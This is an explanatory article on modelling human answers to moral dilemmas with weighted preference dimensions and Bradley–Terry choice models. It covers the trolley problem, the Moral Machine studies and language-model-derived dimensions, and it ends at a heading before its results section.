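# Modelling Human Judgements on Moral Dilemmas with Learned Preference Dimensions

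## How can a moral judgement be written as a choice between numbers?

In a moral dilemma, every available option goes against some moral consideration. Psychologists, economists and computer scientists collect people's answers to such dilemmas, often by the thousand, and fit statistical models to them. A typical model scores each option on a few scales, such as how many lives it saves or how honest it is, and estimates how much each scale affects a person's answers. Researchers use these models to predict answers to new dilemmas, to compare people or countries, and sometimes to inform policy, such as rules on who should get scarce medical treatment. The mathematics was first developed for tournaments, rankings and consumer choice, and scholars still disagree about how well it suits morality.

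### The verdict, the tick and the reasoning

A parent hoping for a promotion could stay late at work, but that would break a promise to help with the children. In *DailyDilemmas*, Chiu, Jiang and Choi (2024) had the language model GPT-4 write 1,360 everyday dilemmas like this one, each with two possible actions and the values on either side, which here are ambition for staying late and trust for keeping the promise.

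The most famous dilemma comes from the philosopher Philippa Foot's *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967). The driver of a runaway tram can only choose between two narrow tracks, one with five workmen on it and the other with one. The tram will kill anyone on the chosen track. Later writers replaced the driver with a bystander at a switch, and the case became known as the trolley problem.

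A person who considers either dilemma makes a moral judgement about which option is right or better. The researcher records a choice, which is a tick beside one of two options in reply to a question with a particular wording. The data don't include the reasoning that led to the judgement.

People can make the same choice for different reasons, as Foot's own argument shows. She compared the tram driver with a judge who can stop a murderous riot only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. In both cases one person would die instead of five, yet most people would steer the tram and be appalled at the framing. One explanation is the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a foreseen side effect when it would be wrong to aim at it. Foot had once found the arguments for the doctrine conclusive, but she came to prefer an explanation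 based on duties. The driver will injure somebody whichever way he steers, so two duties not to injure conflict, and he should do the least injury he can. The judge would have to injure one man to help others, and the duty to help is generally weaker than the duty not to injure. A believer in double effect, a follower of Foot and someone who merely counts the dead would all steer the tram, so their recorded choices would be identical.

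The option a person ticks can also differ from their moral judgement, because the answer depends on the question. Tassy, Oullier and colleagues (2013), in *Discrepancies between Judgment and Choice of Action in Moral Dilemmas*, gave 240 students 15 moral dilemmas and asked of each, "Is it acceptable to…?" and "Would you…?" The students favoured the greater number 43% of the time on the first question and 51% on the second. When the victim was a close relative, such as a parent or a child, the order reversed, to 38% and 30%. Many other experiments ask whether an act is "appropriate", and *Methodological Issues in the Neuroscience of Moral Judgement* objects that this leaves unclear whether a person who agrees thinks the act is required or only permissible. According to *Switching Away from Utilitarianism*, people accept diverting the trolley without thinking that morality requires it. Wojtowicz,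 Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, asked participants which action was "more ethical or understandable", although many actions are understandable without being ethical. A model fitted to answers to one kind of question may therefore be poor at predicting answers to another.

### From features to a probability

Most of these models start from pairwise comparison, in which a researcher shows a person two options and asks them to choose one. People find this easier than ranking a long list. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone made pairwise comparison a scientific method in 1927. In 1952, Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the formula now named after them, which chess ratings also use. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had already studied it in the 1920s.

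For example, suppose the parent from earlier works in mountain rescue, and staying late will save three people who would otherwise die. Option A is to stay, and option B is to go home and keep the promise.

The modeller begins by listing the features of each option. Option A saves three people and breaks one promise; option B does neither. "People saved" and "promises broken" are the preference dimensions, the scales on which options can be placed. Each dimension then gets a weight, a number for how strongly, and in which direction, it moves this person's choices. Let each person saved count 0.5 and a broken promise −1.2. (Both weights are invented.) Multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up gives the option's utility:

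U(A) = (0.5 × 3) + (−1.2 × 1) = 0.3

U(B) = (0.5 × 0) + (−1.2 × 0) = 0

Utility here means only a total score, which need not measure welfare or happiness. Someone who would hardly ever break a promise also has utilities, in which promise-breaking has a very large negative weight.

The last step turns the difference between the two utilities into a probability, by way of the S-shaped logistic curve. This is the Bradley–Terry formula, in which e is the constant 2.718…:

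P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(U(A) − U(B)))

A difference of zero gives a probability of one half. As the difference grows, the probability rises towards 1 without reaching it. The difference for the rescuer is 0.3, and the predicted probability of staying is 0.57. If staying would save five people, the difference rises to 1.3 and the probability to 0.79.

*A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) applies the same steps to the Moral Machine, a website that asks visitors whom a self-driving car should spare.

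The prediction depends only on the differences between the two options, so a feature they share has no effect on it. For example, if the rescuer would break a promise either way, the broken promise doesn't change the prediction. Each extra person saved adds 0.5 to the utility, but the effect on the probability varies. Going from two people to three raises the probability from 0.45 to 0.57, while going from nine to ten raises it by little more than one percentage point, because it is already close to 1.

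A model with too few features can't distinguish between dilemmas that people judge differently. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, analysed the answers of 70,000 volunteers to three versions of the trolley problem. In Switch, someone diverts the trolley away from five people and onto a side track, where it kills one worker. In Loop, the trolley also goes onto a side track, but the worker's body stops it from reaching the five. In Footbridge, someone has to push a large man into its path. On average across countries, 81% endorsed the sacrifice in Switch, 72% in Loop and 51% in Footbridge. All three trade one life for five, so a model with lives as its only dimension must predict the same figure for each.

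A modeller would repair this by adding dimensions. Inverting the logistic curve converts the three percentages to utility differences of about 1.45, 0.94 and 0.04. The modeller could then say that using a death as a means subtracts 0.5 from the difference and that pushing someone by hand subtracts a further 0.9. The model would fit perfectly, but this would not be evidence for it, since three adjustable numbers can always reproduce three percentages. Such a model gains some support only when it predicts answers that were not used to fit it.

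### Where the weights come from, and what one can read from them

A researcher estimates real weights from many of a person's answers, by trying out a set of weights and calculating how probable it makes those answers. Suppose the rescuer would stay for three people and also for five. The weights above give those two answers a joint probability of 0.57 × 0.79, or about 0.45. If the weight on each life were only 0.2, the joint probability would be 0.16, so the first set fits better. A computer searches for the weights that make all the answers together most probable, a method called maximum likelihood.

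When a person has given few answers, the search for the best-fitting weights can produce extreme values. If someone stays every time, for example, the fit keeps improving as the weight on lives grows, without limit. Modellers therefore add a penalty that pulls weights towards zero, as Wojtowicz and colleagues do, or assume that each person's weights probably lie near a group average, as Kim and colleagues do.

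More answers do not help determine the weights if every question has the same structure. If the rescuer is asked a hundred times about three people and one promise, the weights 1.0 and −2.7 fit exactly as well as 0.5 and −1.2, since both give a difference of 0.3. With five people in danger, the predictions differ, and the first pair gives a probability of 0.91 while the second gives 0.79. Wojtowicz and colleagues illustrate the general problem with a student who picks Brown University over Penn State. Most people would guess that small classes influenced the choice and alphabetical order did not, but a standard model treats all the differences between the options as equally plausible causes.

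In moral psychology, this has made real findings hard to interpret. People high in psychopathy are more willing than others to sacrifice one person for five. In *Beyond Trolleyology*, Gawronski and Ng (2024) point out that this could reflect more concern for outcomes or less concern about causing harm. They consider the second much more likely, given what else psychologists know about psychopathy. The usual dilemmas cannot separate the two, because the option that saves more people always violates the norm. That option also nearly always requires acting, so a general reluctance to act looks like respect for the norm. Gawronski and Ng's solution is to write each dilemma in four versions, independently varying whether the action does more good than harm and whether the norm forbids or requires it.

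If the design is good and the weights are well estimated, the safest thing to infer from them is a rate of exchange. With weights of 0.5 and −1.2, one broken promise offsets 2.4 people saved, so the rescuer leans towards going home if staying would save two people and towards staying if it would save three. The size of a single weight is harder to interpret. If both weights double to 1.0 and −2.4, the rate of exchange stays the same, but the probability of staying to save five people rises from 0.79 to 0.93. A person with the doubled weights makes the same trade-off more consistently.

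A model can estimate the rate at which people trade money against pain without explaining why they trade at that rate. *Modeling Morality in 3‐D* (Yu, Siegel and Crockett, 2018) describes experiments in which people chose between money for themselves and electric shocks, either to themselves or to a stranger. The fitted model has one parameter for the trade-off between money and pain and another for how consistently people follow it. On average, participants wanted more money for shocking the stranger than for taking the shocks themselves. They may have given more weight to the stranger's pain, or less value to money earned by causing it. Either would produce the same parameter, so the evidence for the second explanation came from brain scans. In the people who showed the pattern most strongly, regions that respond to reward reacted less to money gained by hurting someone else.

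### Why the model gives odds

People don't always pick the option with the higher utility. A model that assumed they did would be simpler, but a single exception would contradict it. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) notes that a participant's first few answers may look inconsistent with one another, and that an undecided person may answer similar dilemmas differently.

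Economists' standard way of allowing for this is random utility theory. Smeele, Chorus and colleagues (2023) explain in *Towards machine learning for moral choice analysis in health economics* that each option's utility has a systematic part, which comes from the listed features, and a random part, which the researcher cannot observe. The person picks the option with the higher total. If the random part is assumed to follow one particular distribution, the result is exactly the logistic curve.

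The random part covers indecision, slips of attention, and any consideration that mattered to the person but that the researcher left off the list. If the rescuer's child is ill that evening and the model has no dimension for illness, a firm decision to go home will look random.

### Who chooses the dimensions

A lot depends on the list of features. The oldest practice is for researchers to write it themselves. Kim and colleagues, for example, reduced the Moral Machine's characters to features such as "old", "female" and "doctor". Anyone can understand and dispute a list like that, but it contains only the features that the researchers thought of.

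Statistical methods can extract dimensions instead. A language model represents each option's text as an embedding, a long list of numbers that captures much of its meaning. Principal components analysis then finds the directions in which the options differ most. These directions have no names, and the largest differences between texts may not be the morally important ones. More recently, researchers have asked a language model to propose and name the dimensions. Wojtowicz and colleagues obtained ten this way for everyday dilemmas, including moral integrity, social harmony and privacy. The names make the dimensions easier to understand, but they do not establish that the people answering had those considerations in mind.

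### Describing and prescribing

Everything so far concerns how people judge. Moral philosophers have long used general principles to try to answer the separate question of how people ought to judge. The psychologists Elqayam and Evans hold that psychology should describe behaviour, not evaluate or prescribe it. *Utilitarian Moral Judgment Exclusively Coheres with Inference from Is to Ought* considers this position especially apt for moral judgement, where experts agree even less about the right standard than they do about good reasoning.

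The vocabulary makes it easy to confuse a description of people's moral judgements with a claim about what is right. Smeele and colleagues report that some writers use "moral preference" as a normative term, while others use it descriptively, for a person's preference for doing what that person believes to be right. "Utility" is also ambiguous, because utilitarian philosophers use it for the good that right actions produce. In a choice model, a weight of −1.2 on broken promises describes how a person's answers shift when a promise is at stake. That person may still be mistaken about whether breaking promises is wrong, and how wrong it is.

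Kim and colleagues present their model as a step towards a self-driving car with human moral values. Before anyone builds such a car, someone has to argue that it should act on the values people happen to have, and say whose values it should use when people disagree. Better estimates of the weights would not settle either question.

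## What did the Moral Machine show when choices were broken into features?

The Moral Machine, a website about self-driving cars, produced one of the largest collections of answers to moral dilemmas. Between June 2016 and December 2017, about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories made 39.61 million decisions on the site. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) calculated how much each of nine factors sways people's choices on average. Kim and colleagues used some of the same answers to estimate weights for individual people.

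### What visitors saw

In every dilemma, the brakes of a self-driving car have failed. Two pictures show who dies if the car stays on course and who dies if it swerves, and visitors click on one to answer the question "What should the self-driving car do?" In one example, staying on course kills two elderly men and an elderly woman, who are crossing against the signal. Swerving kills the car's three passengers: a man, a woman and a boy.

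Each session has 13 dilemmas. Each group has one to five characters, drawn from a set of twenty that includes a baby in a stroller, a pregnant woman, doctors, executives, athletes, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. Six features get two dilemmas each: species (humans against pets), age (younger against older), gender, physical fitness, social status and group size. The remaining dilemma is entirely random. In every dilemma, the site also randomly varies which group dies if the car does nothing, whether a group is inside the car or on the road, and whether pedestrians are crossing legally. This gives about 26 million possible dilemmas.

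### What an average effect measures

Since chance decides which group is crossing legally, or which one the car will hit if it stays on course, researchers can study one factor by averaging over the others. The statistic that Awad and colleagues used is the average marginal component effect. It is the probability that people spare a group with some feature, minus the probability that they spare a group with the opposite feature. For age, they found:

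P(spared, if younger) − P(spared, if older) = 0.49

In each age dilemma, visitors must spare either a younger group or an older one, so the two groups' probabilities of being spared add up to 1. An effect of 0.49 therefore means that visitors spared the younger group about 75% of the time.

The largest effect was for sparing humans over pets, at about 0.6, which corresponds to sparing the humans 80% of the time. Sparing the larger group came next, followed by sparing the young. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024) gives rounded figures for most of the others: 0.3 to 0.4 for people crossing legally over jaywalkers, 0.3 for high status over low, 0.2 for fit characters over large ones, and 0.1 both for women over men and for pedestrians over passengers. The smallest effect, 0.06, was for staying on course over swerving, a split of 53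 to 47. Visitors could not ask for equal treatment, and *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (Bigman and Gray, 2020) attributes the apparent preference for inequality to that format.

The size of these effects depends partly on which dilemmas the researchers include, so the effects are not simply weights. The site later added a few dilemmas with similar groups on both sides, such as young against young, which Awad and colleagues left out of their main results. In their supplementary material, they estimate that giving such dilemmas equal representation would halve the effects of age, gender, fitness, status and species. For example, a young group has a 75% chance of being spared against an old one and a 50% chance against another young one, which averages to about 62%. An old group averages about 38%. Even if people's preferences about age stay the same, the effect of age falls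 from 0.49 to about 0.25.

The same caution applies to the effects of single characters. Visitors were 15 percentage points more likely to spare a lone girl than a lone adult, and 16 points less likely to spare a lone cat than a lone adult. The difference for the cat is much smaller than the 0.6 for humans over pets, but both single-character figures come from the entirely random dilemmas, where the other side could have up to five characters of any kind. A lone character of any sort would often lose to such a group, so its species could make less difference.

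An average also doesn't show how people differ. The age effect would be about 0.5 if everyone spared the young three times out of four, or if three quarters of people always spared the young and the rest always spared the old. Awad and colleagues looked for differences among the 492,921 visitors who completed a survey of their age, education, gender, income, politics and religion. Splitting people by any one of these never reversed a preference. For example, both men and women favoured sparing women, though women did so more strongly. But the result for each subgroup is still an average, and the subgroup could contain people who disagree completely.

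This matters because the figures have recently been used as a yardstick for language models. In *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2026) gave such dilemmas to 75 configurations of language models, calculated the same nine effects for each, and measured their distance from the human effects. A tenfold increase in model size was associated with a distance about 21% shorter. But this compares a single model with an average over a large and divided population. bin Ahmad and Takemoto found that versions of GPT-4 had effects above 0.9 for sparing both humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones, while the human figure for each was 0.6. A person who always spared humans over pets would have an effect of 1 and would also count as far from human preferences.

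### How countries differed

Awad and colleagues repeated the calculation for each of the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents. They rescaled each effect by how much it varied between countries, so that differences in a weak preference could count for as much as differences in a strong one. A clustering algorithm then grouped the countries with similar profiles, and three clusters emerged:

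- a Western cluster, with North America and much of Europe;
- an Eastern cluster, with countries such as Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia;
- a Southern cluster, with Latin America, France and some territories with French influence.

The preferences for the young and for people of high status were much weaker in the Eastern cluster and much stronger in the Southern one. Southern countries also strongly favoured women and fit characters, and had a weaker preference for humans over pets. The clusters shared a weak preference for pedestrians over passengers and a moderate preference for people who cross legally.

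Some of the differences between countries match what social scientists already knew about them. Countries culturally closer to the United States, as measured by an international poll called the World Values Survey, tended to make choices closer to American ones (a correlation of 0.49). Respondents from more unequal countries distinguished more sharply between people of high and low status. Those from poorer countries with weaker institutions were more tolerant of jaywalkers. Awad and colleagues do not claim to know what causes these patterns, but they take them as a sign that the answers are meaningful, since random clicking would not correlate with national statistics.

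Visitors to the site chose to take part, and most were men in their twenties and thirties who had been to college. When the researchers reweighted the United States answers to match census data on age, gender, income and education, only the weak preference for pedestrians changed much. That is reassuring if, for example, the young women who visited the site think like those who did not, but reweighting cannot check this. The country profiles deserve more caution, because some rest on little more than a hundred people and the researchers did not reweight the answers from other countries.

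### From characters to features

Kim and colleagues set out to predict what a particular person will say about a particular dilemma, which average effects can't do. They used the same kind of choice model as in the mountain-rescue example.

The model represents each outcome as a list of 24 numbers describing the characters it saves. The numbers count the characters of each type and record details such as how many are crossing on a red light. A binary matrix, which is a table of zeros and ones, translates characters into features. It has 18 rows and 24 columns, and the column for "old man", for example, has a one in the rows for "male" and "old". Multiplying the list by this matrix counts how often each feature occurs among the characters saved.

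In the dilemma with the elderly pedestrians, swerving saves two old men and an old woman, so the matrix gives two for "male", one for "female" and three for "old". If the car stays on course, the man, the woman and the boy inside it are saved. The table shows the relevant features, with invented weights for one respondent.

| Feature | Weight | Number saved if the car swerves | Number saved if it stays |
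|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Female | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| Young | 0.8 | 0 | 1 |
| Old | −0.3 | 3 | 0 |
| Crossing on red | −0.2 | 3 | 0 |
| Passenger | −0.1 | 0 | 3 |
| **Utility** | | **0.1** | **2.1** |

The utility of swerving is 2.0 lower than that of staying, so the predicted probability that this respondent chooses to swerve is 1 / (1 + e^2.0), or 0.12. Gender has no influence here, because both outcomes save two males and one female. If an adult man replaced the boy, the difference would shrink to 1.2 and the probability of swerving would rise to 0.23.

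The matrix lets an answer about one character count as evidence about others. If someone saves a female doctor, this may raise the estimated weights on both "doctor" and "female", which would change the predictions for male doctors and for girls. This requires assuming that an old woman's utility is the sum of what "old" and "female" each contribute separately. Other researchers later tested that assumption by training neural networks on the same data.

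### Learning about one person from others

Eighteen weights are a lot to estimate from the 13 answers in a session. Kim and colleagues therefore treat each person as a member of a group, such as a country, and assume that the members' weights scatter around the group's average in a bell-shaped (normal) distribution:

w(person) ~ Normal(w(group), Σ)

A hierarchical model estimates each person's weights and the group's average weights together, using everyone's answers. Before someone has answered anything, the best guess is that their weights equal the group's average. Each answer then moves the estimate towards that person's own weights.

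The covariance matrix, Σ, describes how widely members of the group disagree about each feature and which weights go together. Kim and colleagues expect, for example, that people who put a high value on infants will also put a high value on pregnancy. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the group's average weight is 1.0 for infants and 0.8 for pregnancy, that both have a standard deviation of 0.5, and that the correlation between them is 0.6. If a respondent's answers point to a weight of 1.5 on infants, one standard deviation above average, the expected weight on pregnancy rises by 0.6 × 0.5, from 0.8 to 1.1, even if the respondent has not yet judged a dilemma with a pregnant woman.

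To test the model, Kim and colleagues took the first 13 answers from each of 10,000 randomly chosen respondents. They drew samples of 4 to 128 of these people, fitted the model to each person's first eight answers, and measured its held-out accuracy, the share of the other five answers it predicted correctly. They ran three simpler models on the same task.

- Two of these use a single set of weights for everybody. One puts the weights on characters and the other puts them on features, so comparing them shows what abstraction adds.
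- The full model also uses features but lets the weights differ between people. Its lead over the version with one set of feature weights is meant to show what individual weights add.
- The remaining model estimates each person's weights in isolation, so the full model's lead over it shows what the group adds.

The full model became steadily more accurate as the samples grew. The model of isolated individuals did not improve, because it estimates each person separately. A person's answers to eight dilemmas are evidently more useful for prediction when the model also uses other people's answers.

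However, these comparisons can't show how much of the full model's gain came from linking one weight to another. The full model has both a group average and a covariance matrix, which are missing from the version that treats individuals in isolation and the version with one set of feature weights. Knowing the group's average might account for most of the gain.

Sivill (2019), in *Ethical and Statistical Considerations in Models of Moral Judgments*, also questions the assumption of a normal distribution, under which most people's weights lie close to a group norm. If half a country thinks jaywalkers forfeit their protection and the other half thinks the signal is irrelevant, the average matches neither view, and a model with few answers from each person will pull its estimates for everyone towards that average. Sivill suspects that Kim and colleagues chose the normal distribution mainly for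 convenience.

Sivill also worried that visitors to a game-like website might get bored or not take it seriously, so rebuilt the model with data from a German laboratory. In a virtual-reality experiment there, 201 people drove a car towards obstacles and had to choose a lane. The obstacles were male figures of different ages, some standing and some kneeling, and in some trials the driver's own life was at stake. With six features in place of 18, the model predicted 82% of choices correctly. The approach therefore works outside the Moral Machine, but the result is only weak evidence of how well it would do on a wider range of dilemmas, because a choice between a boy and an old man is simple to describe.

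### Slow answers and close calls

If people weigh options using something like the model's utilities, they should find a dilemma with two nearly equal options difficult, and difficult decisions usually take longer. Kim and colleagues checked this with 22,451 judgements by 1,727 American respondents, excluding answers that took more than two minutes. They measured the certainty of each prediction by its distance from one half. For the respondent above, the certainty is 0.38 when the boy is in the car and 0.27 when a man replaces him, so the second dilemma should take longer. Across the sample, people answered faster when the model was more certain.

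This is better evidence than another correct prediction of a choice, because the researchers fitted the weights to the choices and not to the times. Kim and colleagues take it as evidence that the model represents how people resolve moral dilemmas. But a weaker reading fits equally well, because any model that can tell easy dilemmas from hard ones would show the same link, however people make their decisions. Some scenes may also be slow to take in and hard to predict because they contain many different characters.

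A later model, from Kim, Pescetelli and colleagues' *Hierarchical Drift-Diffusion Model for Moral Dilemma*, uses response times as well as choices. It builds on a standard account of quick decisions, in which evidence builds up, with random fluctuations, until it reaches one of two thresholds. The threshold it reaches determines the choice, and how long it takes to get there determines the response time. In their version, called factor drift diffusion, the person's weights on the moral dimensions determine how fast the evidence builds up and in which direction. They fitted the model to 6,500 decisions by 500 respondents and report that it predicted both choices and response times.

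Response times can help explain why someone makes the same trade-off very consistently. The person might have large weights or might simply be careful, and a logistic model fitted only to choices would give the same large weights in both cases. In a drift-diffusion model, large weights make the evidence build up quickly, so the person is consistent and fast. Being careful corresponds to setting the thresholds further apart, which makes the person consistent but slow.

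### Where the weights might come from

Kim and colleagues took the structure of their model from a theory of moral development. In *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017) ask how children form views about strangers and unfamiliar situations after seeing only a few people make a few decisions. They argue that children work out the weights behind those decisions rather than copying the behaviour.

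In this theory, a person i who makes a decision cares about their own welfare, R(i), and about the welfare of others:

U(i) = (1 − γ) × R(i) + γ × Σ α(j) × R(j)

Σ is a sum over all other people j, γ is how much i cares about others in general, and α(j) is how much i cares about j in particular. Nobody could learn a separate α for everyone, so the theory calculates it by adding up weights for different relationships: kin, members of the same group, people who have returned favours, people who belong to a wider cooperative community, and people in general. A sixth weight, on oneself, determines γ. If someone's weights are 0.4 for kin, 0.2 for the group and 0.1 for everyone, then a brother in the same group gets 0.7 and an outsider gets 0.1. Once a child has worked out these weights, they also apply to a cousin the child has never met.

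Children then have to settle on their own weights, and the theory gives them two motives. One is to agree with the people they value, beginning with a parent. If the parent cares about the group, the child starts to value its other members too, and is then drawn towards their weights. This can spread values through a society but mostly blends those that are already there. The other motive is for children to make their principles fit their feelings. Huckleberry Finn's principles give little weight to Jim, who has escaped from slavery, but Huck grows fond of him. Huck can reduce the conflict by giving less weight to group membership and more to people in general, which makes many others besides Jim matter more to him. An attachment can therefore produce values that nobody in the society held before. Hatred of one person can instead narrow someone's concern.

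Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested this by simulation. In an artificial society of twenty agents, a learner who saw mostly its own relatives and group soon inferred their weights accurately but remained unsure about outsiders. The simulations show that such learning is possible and how it might develop over generations, but they include no data from children or adults.

The Moral Machine does not provide that missing test. Its visitors judge strangers, so nearly all the relationships in the theory are absent, and traits such as "old" and "doctor" replace them. Kim and colleagues also use hierarchical inference to estimate the respondents' weights, whereas the theory uses it to explain how a child infers other people's weights. Their results show that the method estimates weights well, but do not show how the respondents acquired them.

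### Dimensions chosen by hand

In both Moral Machine studies, researchers chose the dimensions themselves and used the data only to estimate the effects or weights. Some of their choices were debatable. To study social status, for example, the website grouped pregnant women with doctors and executives as characters of high "social value", and put homeless people with criminals at the bottom. The result Awad and colleagues published compares only executives with homeless people, though they note that the wider grouping gives an effect of similar size. Kim and colleagues also chose the ones and zeros in their matrix themselves.

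Kim and colleagues suggest that a future model could learn the matrix as well, and they name statistical methods that infer hidden features from data. Such methods could still find only features present in the dilemmas the website showed. In those dilemmas, every character's age and occupation was known for certain, every death was certain, and no character had made a promise, told a lie or caused the brakes to fail.

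## Can the dimensions be learned from text, and do they predict choices?

The Moral Machine's designers chose every difference between their two pictures, so they knew what the differences were. Two written actions differ in length, tone, setting, the people involved and many other ways that nobody has fully listed. Wojtowicz and colleagues represent each action by an embedding of 4,096 numbers, and a model would need to estimate a weight for each one, but their participants made only 20 choices each. With so many more weights than choices, the model would almost certainly fit perfectly, so, as with the three versions of the trolley problem, the fit would not be evidence about which differences mattered.

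Their remedy, which they call "weights to words", is to reduce the 4,096 numbers to ten dimensions before looking at anyone's choices. A language model proposes the dimensions by listing reasons people might prefer one action to another. Language models have learned from a lot of text in which people explain their choices, so they can usually offer sensible reasons when asked in words. A standard choice model fitted to embeddings doesn't use that knowledge.

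### Where the dilemmas came from

The actions come from DailyDilemmas. Chiu and colleagues built it from short descriptions of everyday actions drawn from Reddit forums, choosing ones they expected some disagreement about. GPT-4 expanded each description into a background, a complication and a question. For example, it turned "When you don't like a certain food, eating it" into a dinner where a friend has worked hard on a dish the guest dislikes, and the guest can either eat it anyway or admit to disliking it. GPT-4 then wrote a short story about how each action might turn out badly, listed the people affected and named the values at stake for them. Chiu and colleagues kept 80 dilemmas on each of 17 topics from a pool of more than 50,000.

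The collection was built to test language models, and no human answers to it were gathered. One finding was that all six models tested favoured values of self-expression over values of survival, such as economic and physical security.

The evidence that the dilemmas resemble real ones is modest. Chiu and colleagues took 30 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, found the three most similar dilemmas for each, and judged about half of these 90 to be a real match. They made these judgements themselves because some of the content might upset outside annotators. They also acknowledge that both GPT-4 and Reddit lean towards Western views. The mix of values in the dilemmas comes from GPT-4. When Chiu and colleagues sorted the values by a psychological theory of moral foundations, fairness was the most common and purity was rare. A method that learns its dimensions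 from these dilemmas is therefore unlikely to find one for purity, even though purity matters to some people.

### From reasons to ten named scales

Wojtowicz and colleagues took 300 actions from DailyDilemmas and processed them in five stages. They used a language model, Qwen3-32B, for the reading and judging.

1. They sampled 100 pairs of actions, some with similar embeddings and some with very different ones, so that the reasons would cover both fine and coarse distinctions. Suppose that one pair combines actions from two dilemmas: an employee risks a stable job to expose a company that is hiding a drug's side effects, and the dinner guest eats the disliked dish.
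2. For each pair, the language model imagined a large and varied group of people choosing between the actions, and gave five reasons for each side. The instructions asked for short, general preferences that would apply to many other actions. "Values honesty towards the public" would be acceptable, but "wants the drug company exposed" would not. A hundred pairs give about a thousand reasons.
3. The language model merged reasons that expressed the same theme and condensed the commonest themes into named dimensions. Each dimension had to describe one quality that an action can have more or less of. A scale running from honesty to kindness would break this rule, since an action can be both honest and kind.
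4. The language model then compared pairs of actions on each dimension, judging which had more of the quality or whether the difference was negligible. It saw each pair twice, in opposite orders, and the researchers kept only the consistent judgements. A Bradley–Terry model converted these into a score, s, for each action. Here the formula describes the language model's judgements about, say, privacy, and not a person's judgement about what is right.
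5. Finally, they looked for a direction in embedding space that matches each dimension. A direction, v, is a list of 4,096 numbers. Multiplying each by the corresponding number in an action's embedding, φ(a), and adding up the results gives v · φ(a), which should come as close as possible to the action's score. The best v minimises

Σ (s(a) − v · φ(a))² + α × |v|²

where the sum runs over all the actions, |v|² is the sum of the squared entries of v, and α sets the strength of a penalty on large entries. Once v is known, a computer can place any new action on the scale from its embedding alone.

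The language model generated more than ten dimensions. Wojtowicz and colleagues kept the ten along which the 300 actions vary most, and the table lists them from most to least variation.

| Dimension | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Public exposure | Personal boundaries, no public scrutiny |
| Informality | Legal or official processes | Direct, personal solutions |
| Tradition adherence | Departing from established norms | Following norms and customs |
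| Financial prudence | Spending for immediate pleasure | Long-term financial stability |
| Efficiency | Slow, complex or wasteful | Quick and practical |
| Decisiveness | Delaying or avoiding a decision | Deciding promptly and confidently |
| Moral integrity | Compromising one's ethics for convenience or gain | Honesty and moral consistency |
| Creativity | Standard approaches | Originality and self-expression |
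| Social harmony | Personal goals before the group | Group cohesion and shared norms |
| Structure preference | Flexible and spontaneous | Planned and orderly |

This selection rule favours qualities that vary a lot in the texts, whether or not they matter morally. Moral integrity ranks only seventh, and no dimension covers harm, the number of people affected or fairness, although fairness was common among the values GPT-4 named. Scales such as efficiency and creativity could help to predict choices without describing anyone's moral reasons.

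### From twenty choices to one person's weights

Suppose a participant has to choose between actions A and B. The model first works out how far apart they are on each dimension k:

u(k) = v(k) · (φ(A) − φ(B))

Multiplying each u(k) by w(k), the participant's weight on that dimension, and adding up the results gives the difference in utility:

U(A) − U(B) = w(1)u(1) + … + w(10)u(10)

The Bradley–Terry formula turns this into a probability, as it did for the mountain rescuer. A difference between the embeddings that lies outside the ten directions does not affect the probability.

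Let A be exposing the drug company and B be eating the dish. Suppose, with invented numbers, that A is 0.6 higher than B on moral integrity, 1.0 lower on privacy, 0.4 lower on social harmony and equal on everything else. The participant picks A. If all the weights start at zero and a moderate penalty keeps them small, fitting the model to this one choice gives weights of 0.22 on integrity, −0.36 on privacy and −0.15 on harmony. The predicted probability of choosing A rises from 0.50 to 0.64.

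The model's weights now imply that the participant dislikes privacy more than they like integrity. This is only because the two actions differ most in privacy, and after a single choice each weight is proportional to the difference on its dimension. The participant may have thought only about honesty. Choices that combine integrity and privacy differently would correct the mistake, but 20 choices are not many for estimating ten weights.

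Wojtowicz and colleagues therefore let some participants correct the model in words. After each choice, they saw statements about the three dimensions on which the actions differed most, with each difference measured relative to the largest found on that dimension. The statements used five levels of wording, from "downplay" through "are neutral about" to "prioritize". Our participant might read "You value moral integrity", "You downplay privacy" and "You underweight social harmony". One group could affirm or remove each statement, and another could change its level.

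Each level stands for a number, c, which is zero for neutral. For the group that affirmed or removed statements, the model averages the numbers for each dimension:

m(k) = (1 / T(k)) × Σ z(t,k) × c(t,k)

T(k) is the number of choices after which dimension k appeared on screen, and the sum runs over those choices. For choice t, z(t,k) is 1 if the participant affirmed the statement and 0 if they removed it. For the group that re-rated the statements, c is the number for the level the participant picked, and z is not needed.

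The averages m(k) serve as a prior, which is a starting estimate for the weights that the choices can then revise. After rescaling them to match the overall size of the weights fitted from choices alone, the model finds the weights that minimise

−Σ log P(choice t) + (λ/2) × Σ w(k)² + (μ/2) × Σ (w(k) − m(k))²

The first two terms are standard. One measures the fit to the choices, and the other is a penalty that pulls the weights towards zero. The third term pulls the weights towards the participant's edits. The numbers λ and μ set the strength of these two pulls.

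If our participant affirms the statements about integrity and harmony but removes the one about privacy, the rescaled prior is 0.37 for integrity, 0 for privacy and −0.25 for harmony. This assumes that the levels' numbers equal the differences above and that λ and μ are both 1. The fitted weights become 0.30, −0.19 and −0.20. The weight on privacy roughly halves, but it doesn't reach zero because the choice itself still counts as evidence.

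Removing a statement and re-rating it let participants express different things. Someone may value privacy highly and still think that exposing the company is right, because honesty matters more in this case. If that person removes "You downplay privacy", the estimate only moves towards zero, but re-rating lets them change the statement to "You value privacy".

### What the experiment found

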